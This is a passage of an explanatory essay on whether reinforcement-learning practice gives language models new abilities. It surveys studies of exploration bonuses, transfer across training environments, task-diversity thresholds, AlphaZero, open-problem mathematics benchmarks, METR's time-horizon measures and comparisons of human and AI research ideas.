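More random sampling only partly helps. Yue and colleagues raised the practised model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems at large $k$. Practice had apparently changed which approaches the model tried, as well as how often it varied its wording.

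Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead rewarded variety during training. As a model writes an answer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. Averaging these lists gives a vector $h$ that summarises the answer. For a group of attempts with vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_k$, the reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i + \beta\, h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top$$

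Here $r_i$ is the usual pass-or-fail reward, $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large if an attempt's vector points in a direction that few other attempts share. An unusual wrong answer therefore gets some reward, but a correct answer normally gets more.

On AIME problems, a 7-billion-weight model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with standard RLVR did in 256. It also no longer fell behind its starting model at large $k$. So practice does not have to reduce variety. But matching the starting model is a weaker achievement than solving problems the starting model never could. The bonus also rewards answers that the model represents as different, whether or not the difference reflects a useful idea.

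### Small models and limited compute

Nearly all the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, the sizes academic groups can afford to train. Qwen models are especially common, and they can give misleading results. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, and it got better at mathematics. When they did the same to OLMo 3, a model from another family, its score on primary-school word problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so Qwen's gain must have come from strengthening habits it already had. Yuan and colleagues used a Llama model partly to avoid this problem.

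It is also hard to find a starting model that hasn't already had relevant training. NVIDIA began its prolonged training with a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and Yue and colleagues began their programming experiments with models already trained to follow instructions. Even a base model's training data may include many worked solutions that resemble its later practice tasks. The model is then more likely to succeed without practice, so practice looks less important than it would be for unfamiliar tasks. The opposite error is possible for agents, because a base model that can't operate a tool will fail every task that needs one, and learning the right commands could then look like a large new ability.

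NVIDIA's prolonged run took about 16,000 chip-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 chips. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and 200,000 chips provide that much compute in about five minutes. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the base model at large $k$. They suggest that the lack of extended interaction with an environment may be one reason for the limits they found.

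More compute could change the results in either direction. A larger base model succeeds occasionally at more tasks, so practice has more successes to reinforce, and a longer run leaves more time for the sudden improvements seen in DELTA. But the pressure that reduced variety in small models would also act for longer, unless developers counteract it. A direct test would need a leading laboratory to publish pass@k for one of its largest models before and after practice, on hard problems whose answers can't be guessed.

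## Training experiments: transfer to tasks never practised

A model that gets better at the problems it practises, whether by learning new skills or sharpening old ones, may not improve at anything else. Several groups have measured how far practice transfers to other environments, and some have also varied how many environments the model practises in.

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a developer can add to training: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with different rules. They argue that models need to train under different rules to cope with unfamiliar ones later. They report no experiment, but other groups have tested parts of the claim.

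### Four hundred kinds of puzzle

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*. Each one generates unlimited problems of a single kind, such as sorting a list, completing a Sudoku grid or finding a route that visits every point in a network once. A program checks the answers, which is often easier than solving the problems. In the integration environment, for example, the program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the program itself never has to integrate. The model can't run code and has to work through each problem in writing.

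Every environment starts at its easiest difficulty level and adds a harder one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level. This keeps success rates in the range where a model can learn. In a sorting environment limited to easy lists, the model mastered them and stopped improving. When the researchers instead allowed a very wide range of difficulty from the start, few problems were at a useful level.

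To test transfer, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random and drew 50 problems from each. They used the other 350 to build training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller sets. They then trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on each set under identical conditions. All four models did better on the 50 held-out environments when trained on larger sets.

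The models that practised in one environment lacked variety rather than problems, since a single environment can generate as many problems as anyone wants. This supports the variety hypothesis's prediction that models transfer further when they train in more environments. But the same people wrote the practised and held-out environments, and drew them from the same sources, such as programming contests and logic puzzles. In all of them, the model reads a complete problem and writes one answer. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the environments arguably differ more in their tasks than in their rules.

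Zeng and colleagues also trained a small model on all 400 environments after it had been trained on the tasks from NVIDIA's prolonged training until it stopped improving. About 1,100 chip-hours in the new environments raised its average score on six public tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing on the original tasks instead raised it by only 0.5 points in 3,600 chip-hours. So the plateau was due at least partly to the tasks rather than the model. However, the new environments also used adaptive difficulty, and this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the new tasks.

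### Spreading a fixed number of problems

Practice problems and computing time both cost money, so developers need to know how to spend a limited budget. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first compared practice on 25,000 real programming problems with practice on 81,000. The larger set brought little extra improvement, and progress levelled off early with both.

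They then trained an 8-billion-weight model on 20,000 synthetic problems, either all from one environment or 5,000 from each of four, including that one. In the first environment, the model had to write a program that turned given inputs into given outputs. In the other three, it received a program and had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or find an input that would make a test fail.

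The model that practised in four environments did better than the other version on mathematics, which neither had practised. On programming, it did slightly worse with one attempt but better with ten. Varied practice may therefore counteract some of the loss of variety that RLVR often causes. Similarly, a Llama model did better on mathematics after practising on 20,000 synthetic problems from the four environments than after practising on 25,000 real programming problems.

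The type of environment may matter more here than the number. Predicting a program's output is more like solving a mathematics problem than writing a program is, because the model has to calculate step by step. Practice on 20,000 prediction problems alone might therefore have helped with mathematics just as much.

### Diminishing returns, and environments built from others

In other experiments, more environments added little. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, trained a 4-billion-weight model in 50 or 300 environments, and also built new environments by combining these. If one environment's output is the right kind of input for another, a program can join them into a longer problem and still check the answer automatically. Some of the combined problems required the model to carry out a chain of operations in order, or to work out which order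 produces a given result. Others required it to solve several unrelated problems at once.

| Practice | Average score on public tests |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2 |
| 50 separate environments | 50.2 |
| 300 separate environments | 50.4 |
| Composites of 50 environments | 50.8 |
| Composites of 300 environments | 51.9 |

Increasing the number of separate environments from 50 to 300 added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. All the versions practised on 6,400 problems, so the increase also cut practice in each environment from 128 problems to about 21. The result doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues, whose largest increase was from 16 environments to 256 and whose test problems were more like the practised ones.

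*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports diminishing returns, for agents that use software tools. Its models gained more when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 than when it rose from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the gain per environment may not have fallen. A 4-billion-weight model trained in all 85 environments scored higher on average than models of the same size that other groups had trained in 191 and 526. The training methods also differed, but the number of environments is a poor measure of useful variety.

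Developers can get more out of their existing environments by combining them. Xiang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-weight model, whose average score rose from 48.2 to 48.8 with separate environments and to 51.3 with composites. Another model of that size rose from 58.8 to 60.1 with separate environments and to 61.1 with composites. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that models learn to combine skills by practising combinations. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, because a chain earns partial credit for every correct step before the first mistake, and denser rewards can help on their own.

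The 4-billion-weight model earned more reward when it practised in separate environments than when it practised on composites, but separate practice led to worse results on the public tests. A developer who looked only at the training scores would therefore have chosen the wrong method.

### Moving agents to another environment

The problems in most of these experiments shared a format. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, moved agents between environments with different actions and feedback. Each agent practised in one of five environments: an online shop, a quiz with a search engine, a game about crafting items, a simulated household, or a grid world in which it follows instructions. The researchers then tested it in all five. These are the scores of a 7-billion-weight model:

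| Practised in | Shop | Search quiz | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 31 | 34 | 27 | 67 |
| Shop | **87** | 33 | 41 | 24 | 79 |
| Search quiz | 47 | **46** | 35 | 17 | 80 |
| Crafting | 38 | 32 | **81** | 32 | 78 |
| Household | 34 | 30 | 36 | **92** | 73 |
| Grid world | 10 | 29 | 39 | 28 | **89** |

Practice raised the model's score by 15 to 65 points in the environment it practised in, but by only 3.4 points on average in the others. A smaller model gained 3.3 points on average in environments it hadn't practised in. Transfer within one environment was much stronger. After practising only easy shopping tasks, the larger model improved its score on hard ones from 17 to 78.

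The best transfer between environments was from the search quiz to the shop. Xi and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and found that practice on the quiz had taught the model to write better queries and pick out relevant details from long results. Both skills are also useful in the shop, so they are the kind of shared element that Thorndike and Woodworth had in mind.

The worst result was also in the shop, after practice in the grid world. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. Practising the crafting game first didn't prevent the damage. An agent that did so scored 38 in the shop before it practised in the grid world and 23 afterwards.

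Models learned several environments in a row with little forgetting. One that practised the shop and then the crafting game did slightly better at crafting than a model that had practised only crafting, and its shop score hardly changed. A company can therefore keep adding environments for each kind of work it wants done. But research often involves work that nobody has foreseen, and the small average gain in unpractised environments is more relevant to that work.

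Part of the poor transfer may come from the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, shows it results and manages its memory. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the harness and kept the tasks the same. They wrote three versions of each of five components, enough for $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses, and trained a model with 18 of them. They chose the 18 so that any two versions of different components appeared together equally often. They then tested the model with 18 other combinations and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is not built from these components.

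Across three collections of tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 21.9 before practice, 29.8 after practice with one harness and 39.0 after practice with 18. With a different training algorithm, the difference was smaller, with averages of 33.9 after practice with one harness and 36.9 after practice with 18. On a set of professional tasks in Claude Code, practice with one harness slightly lowered the score, while practice with 18 more than doubled it. So a practised agent that fails in a new environment may have the necessary skill but be unable to use it through unfamiliar tools. Practice with a modest variety of harnesses can greatly reduce this problem, but it teaches the model to work with new tools rather than to do new kinds of work.

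### Mathematics as practice for other subjects

Many reasoning models have practised largely on mathematics, and the evidence on whether this helps in other subjects is mixed. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. The training method can also affect transfer. When they trained one model on the same mathematics problems in different ways, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, whereas imitating worked solutions often worsened it.

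Transfer also depends on the subject being tested. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that practice in other subjects easily improved models' results in mathematics, programming and science, while results on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved mostly with practice on those same tasks. Mathematics, programming and science are common in the text that models are trained on before practice. This suggests that some transfer consists of making better use of what the model learned from that text. If so, practice would transfer least to new fields, about which little has been written.

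A model may improve more at mathematics by practising varied tasks than by practising mathematics problems alone. Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of a small model for the same number of steps, one on about 103,000 mathematics problems and the other in their 400 environments. The second copy scored about two points higher on average across the six tests. It was unsurprisingly better at programming and logic, but it also did better on two of the sets of mathematics problems and about equally well on the others, which came from AIME.

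### Harder problems, combinations and different approaches

Average scores don't show how the new problems differ from the practised ones. *OMEGA* separates three kinds of difference, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

| What is new in the test | What the model practises | What the test requires | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater difficulty | Counting rectangles inside an octagon | Counting them inside a 12-sided polygon | Often large, but uneven |
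| A combination of skills | Finding common factors of whole numbers; finding roots of polynomials | Finding common factors of polynomials | Small |
| A different approach | Counting arrangements of letters case by case | Counting too many, then subtracting the invalid ones | Almost none |

In each experiment, a model with 7 billion weights practised on 1,000 problems, and the tests of greater difficulty used problems one level harder than those it had practised. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the model scored about 30% before practice, then gained 61 points at the practised levels and 53 at the harder level. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the practised levels but only 8 at the harder one. On common factors of whole numbers, its score at the third level rose from 6% to 10% after practice at the first two. Its score at the fifth level stayed at 3%,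 even after practice at the first four.

Practice even lowered the model's performance on one set of matrix problems, which needed a different approach and on which it had done unusually well before. Like Luchins's participants in the water jar experiments, the model apparently became less likely to use a better method after practising a familiar one.

These results count against the idea that any practice will eventually produce new approaches. They don't test the variety hypothesis, because each model practised only one or two narrow kinds of problem. In human terms, they resemble a study of routine rather than adaptive expertise. Zeng and colleagues included 500 *OMEGA* problems as one of their six tests, and models improved more on these after practising in 400 environments than after practising mathematics. But they report a single score for all 500, so the improvement could have come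 entirely from harder versions of familiar problems. A better test would train models in hundreds of environments, then separately score them on problems that need an approach none of those environments taught.

### A threshold for variety

Training on a wider variety of tasks could change the kind of method a model learns, not just add separate skills. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small networks from scratch by prediction, without reinforcement learning. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples of an input $x$, also eight numbers, with an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, and learned to predict the output for each new input. In the tests its weights were fixed, so it had to work out a new task from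 the examples alone, which is called in-context learning.

Suppose training used $M$ different hidden lists. A network can then follow one of two strategies. It can compare the examples with the lists it knows and average those that fit:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, and $p_i$ is large if list $i$ predicts the examples well. No other strategy does better on the practised tasks, but it fails on a list unlike any of them. Alternatively, the network can calculate an answer directly from the examples, using a standard method called ridge regression:

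$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

In this formula, $X$ contains the inputs and $y$ the outputs. The method works for any hidden list, including new ones.

With up to about 64 practised tasks, the networks behaved as if they were looking up known lists, and they did very well on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards the general method. The effect of additional training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the network rely more on the lists it knew, while above it, more examples brought the network closer to the general method, even though looking up known lists would still have given a slightly better training score.

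If something similar is true of RLVR, the same extra practice could make a model narrower when it has few environments, as in Sutskever's story, and broader when it has many, as the variety hypothesis predicts. However, larger networks needed more tasks to cross the threshold, so models with far more weights might need a great deal of variety.

Later work has shown that a large number of training tasks isn't enough. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treated each hidden list as a direction in space and limited how widely the practised directions were spread. Some networks handled new tasks within the practised range but failed outside it, however many tasks they had seen. The networks also succeeded on nearly opposite directions only when the practised directions reached about 120 degrees from a central one. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on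 In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the right kind of variety lets a model succeed on tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. In that setting, variety also speeds up learning, because the model first learns what the tasks share and then quickly learns how they differ.

A network may also lose the general method as training continues. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reviews several experiments in which a network first generalised and later switched to memorised solutions. Raventós and colleagues had also seen that networks trained below their threshold came closest to the general method partway through training and then moved away from it.

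All these tasks have the same mathematical form, so even the new ones closely resemble the practised ones. None of the environment studies found a comparable threshold, but they compared at most four different numbers of environments, so they could easily have missed one.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The most extreme practice so far has been in games with fixed rules. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from human games and then played against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned without human games. It started with random moves, played only against itself, and overtook the strongest existing programs in chess, Go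 and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

The strict execution hypothesis can't explain this, since AlphaZero started by moving at random and had no skill to sharpen. AlphaZero also avoided the shortage of successes that stops language models from learning very hard tasks. A random player would almost never beat a champion, but AlphaZero always played an opponent of its own strength. Every game of Go has a winner, so about half of its attempts succeeded at every stage of training. Zeng and colleagues' environments adapt their difficulty for a similar purpose.

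People could learn from game-playing programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players' decisions improved and they tried new moves more often. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal calculations and showed four leading chess grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Four people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but AlphaZero's practice had evidently produced ideas that were new to experts and could be taught. AlphaZero practised each game separately, so it didn't need a variety of games to produce these ideas.

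The same kind of practice can leave large gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although human amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. Other researchers later tried to remove the weakness through further training, but new opponents still found ways to win. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, presumably without ever meeting an opponent that played like this.

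Original moves in Go do not settle whether practice can produce original research. Even after a strange move, the game soon ends and the rules determine who won, so AlphaZero could learn whether a new concept was useful by using it in games. Galois had no such test for group theory when he proposed it. AlphaZero was also given its goal, and its training would not have rewarded it for inventing a better game.

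Some research resembles a game with fixed rules. A laboratory looking for cheaper ways to train a model can measure the result of each idea, as Patel pointed out, and practice might well produce methods as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37. But an experiment can take days and be expensive, so a system may get far less practice than AlphaZero, which could play tens of millions of games.

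## Benchmarks of research on unsolved problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Most benchmarks have known answers, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of research ability. Several newer ones use problems that are unsolved or whose solutions are unpublished. Nearly all of them test whether models can solve problems that people have already posed. Researchers have run a few experiments on whether models can find good research ideas, but they have rarely tried to test whether models can open new fields.

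### Open problems that a program can check

When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, it rarely says how many others the model tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". One remedy is to set the list of problems in advance, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it expanded to 50 problems in July 2026.

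According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board of three mathematicians sorts them into four tiers. For the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier, "Breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics.

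Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody has found a correct one yet. For example, one problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A verifier only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are $2^{446{,}224}$ possible grids, so nobody can find a solution by trying them all.

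In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported that three people and the company's model, Claude, had solved a problem from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI in the benchmark's change log. The day before, it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although AI had helped. That problem, which goes back to Galois's ideas, was to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular group of about ten million symmetries. One of its solvers thought it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions that people directed but would probably not have reached without AI. The number of solutions credited to AI therefore depends partly on the rules for assigning credit.

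The value of a solution can also be hard to judge. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI settled a 2019 conjecture that the two mathematicians who proposed it had tried several times to solve. One of them planned to publish the solution. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem, having decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. This may have been the right decision, but Daniel Litt, a member of the editorial board, had warned Epoch AI in January about judging problems in hindsight. Looking at the finished proof is often the best way to judge a problem's difficulty, he explained, but it makes it easy to dismiss anything a model proves as not very hard after all.

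A verifier can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept. The benchmark also favours combinatorics and number theory, where problems often ask for a specific object. Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage for each model, because it retires a problem once someone solves it.

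### Proofs checked by software or by referees

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* requires models to write their proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

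Bloom could only choose from problems that neither people nor AI had solved, which partly explains why this result seems very low compared with AI's famous successes elsewhere. If he had drawn up the list a year earlier, it would probably have included the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and GPT-6 Astra produced two such results without help for at most $20,400, including the cost of its 66 failures.

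The First Proof project instead uses problems that mathematicians have recently solved but not published. This guarantees that the problems are solvable, and the people who solved them can say how hard they were. Anyone could submit solutions to the first batch in February 2026. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had helped.

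For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the tests themselves, giving ten problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three harnesses that university teams had built around public models. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. *Nature* called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

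At least one system earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems, meaning its solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's score at six or seven. Abouzaid and colleagues had chosen problems that slightly weaker models failed to solve in 30 minutes, so the set was harder for AI than a random sample would have been.

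Several results fit the recombination hypothesis well. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about bands in space, closely related to a famous one he had already solved. He thought a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him.

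On other problems, the systems found arguments that differed from the human ones. One solution to a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow took a new approach that impressed the referees. Litt told Scientific American about the first batch that "nothing in math is totally without precedent," so it is hard to say whether such an argument goes beyond recombining known ideas.

The referees also noticed that many solutions handled the routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest one, for instance by attributing it to "standard arguments". The execution hypothesis predicts this kind of failure.

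The time people needed was a poor guide to what AI could do. The heat-flow problem had taken its authors four to five weeks. Larry Guth's problem about stretching four-dimensional boxes had taken him about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Ten problems are too few to establish how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for AI. A loose relationship would matter because the most widely used measure of AI's progress in machine-learning research relies on human time.

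### Training on the test problem

A verifier automatically returns the score that reinforcement learning needs, so anyone with a verifier could have a model practise on the unsolved problem itself. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026), Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a separate copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for each problem, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Each copy made 25,600 attempts at its problem, in 50 rounds of 512.

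The problems had graded scores instead of pass-or-fail checks. One was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in which a solver divides the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups. For each whole number $k$, the solver then counts the pairs in which a number from the first group exceeds a number from the second by exactly $k$. Erdős asked how small the largest of these counts can be. For large $n$ the answer is a fixed fraction of $n$, which mathematicians had narrowed to between about 0.379 and 0.381. Any explicit division gives an upper limit on this fraction, so a slightly better division earns a slightly better score.

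Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but in research one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximised

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose a cautious strategy always scores 0.6, while a risky one scores 1.0 in 1% of attempts and 0.1 in the rest. The cautious strategy has a much higher average. But with $\beta = 20$, the average of $e^{\beta R}$ is about 30 times as high for the risky strategy, so training favours it. The program also stored promising solutions and had the model improve on them in later attempts.

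| Problem | Best human result | Previous best AI result | After training on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a program on an A100 chip, in microseconds | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| Programming contest score (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

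The researchers reported every problem they tried. The method set records on most of them, but only matched the record for packing circles into a square and fell short on one inequality.

Practice does seem to have led to discoveries here. The model's weights changed as it practised, and it ended with better solutions than any found by people or other AI systems. The untrained model did worse with the same number of attempts, so the amount of searching alone does not explain the records. With graded scores, each improvement gave the model a better starting point for the next, much as short tasks made the 20-step task learnable.

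But the discoveries were limited. The new limit for the overlap problem improves on the old one by about one part in 8,000. People had chosen the problems and the scores, and each copy of the model practised for a single problem and did not have to get better at others. The experiment shows that practice can lead to discoveries when someone can score partial progress, but most research has no such score.

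### METR's tests of machine-learning research

Machine-learning research is unusual because many of its results are numbers that a computer can measure. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, an early benchmark of such research. It had seven open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. But the experts made better use of extra time and were slightly ahead after eight hours.

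METR later included these tasks in a larger suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model completes half the time. If a task takes people time $t$ and a model's horizon is $h$, the model's chance of success is

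$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ from the model's successes and failures. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human experts used for comparison usually know as little about a task's background as a new employee would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the tasks differ in ways that human completion time doesn't capture.

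This suite has become too easy to measure current models precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, METR has only a handful of long tasks from which to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

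Even an accurate time horizon can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The trend may not extend to other kinds of work, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures,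 mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and laboratories have concentrated their training.

METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the findings from an article in MIT Technology Review. METR added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable results, but models did worse on the judgement tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers graded. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

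Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the grades suggest that models improved considerably in a year. Some of that improvement may have come from practice on checkable tasks, which would mean practice helped with a skill that nobody had scored automatically. Other changes to the models could also explain it.

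Both of METR's additions make measurement more expensive. To time three experts on a 100-hour task, METR has to pay for 300 hours of skilled work. Open-ended tasks need expert graders for every new model, and the graders may disagree. Real work also depends on context that self-contained tasks leave out. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original suite. Studying a laboratory's work directly is also difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

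### Judging research ideas

Designing an evaluation is similar to finding a research question, because it involves deciding what is worth measuring. The largest direct comparison of people's and models' research ideas began in 2024. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 experts in language-processing research to write one proposal each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in a similar style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

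| | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by AI | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty. But many of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot, so the study did not compare the model's ideas with the researchers' best ones. Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the model generated for each topic were distinct, so generating more eventually added hardly anything new.

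In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea. The AI ideas' average overall score fell by about two points, compared with about 0.6 for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

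The reviewers in the first study apparently overrated AI ideas that sounded good. Jiang found that language models also overrate ideas that sound novel, so experts and AI judges may make similar mistakes. The comparison was small and used a model from 2024, so it doesn't establish how good current models' ideas are. But it suggests that ratings of untested ideas are unsuitable as a benchmark, and even less suitable as a reward for training.

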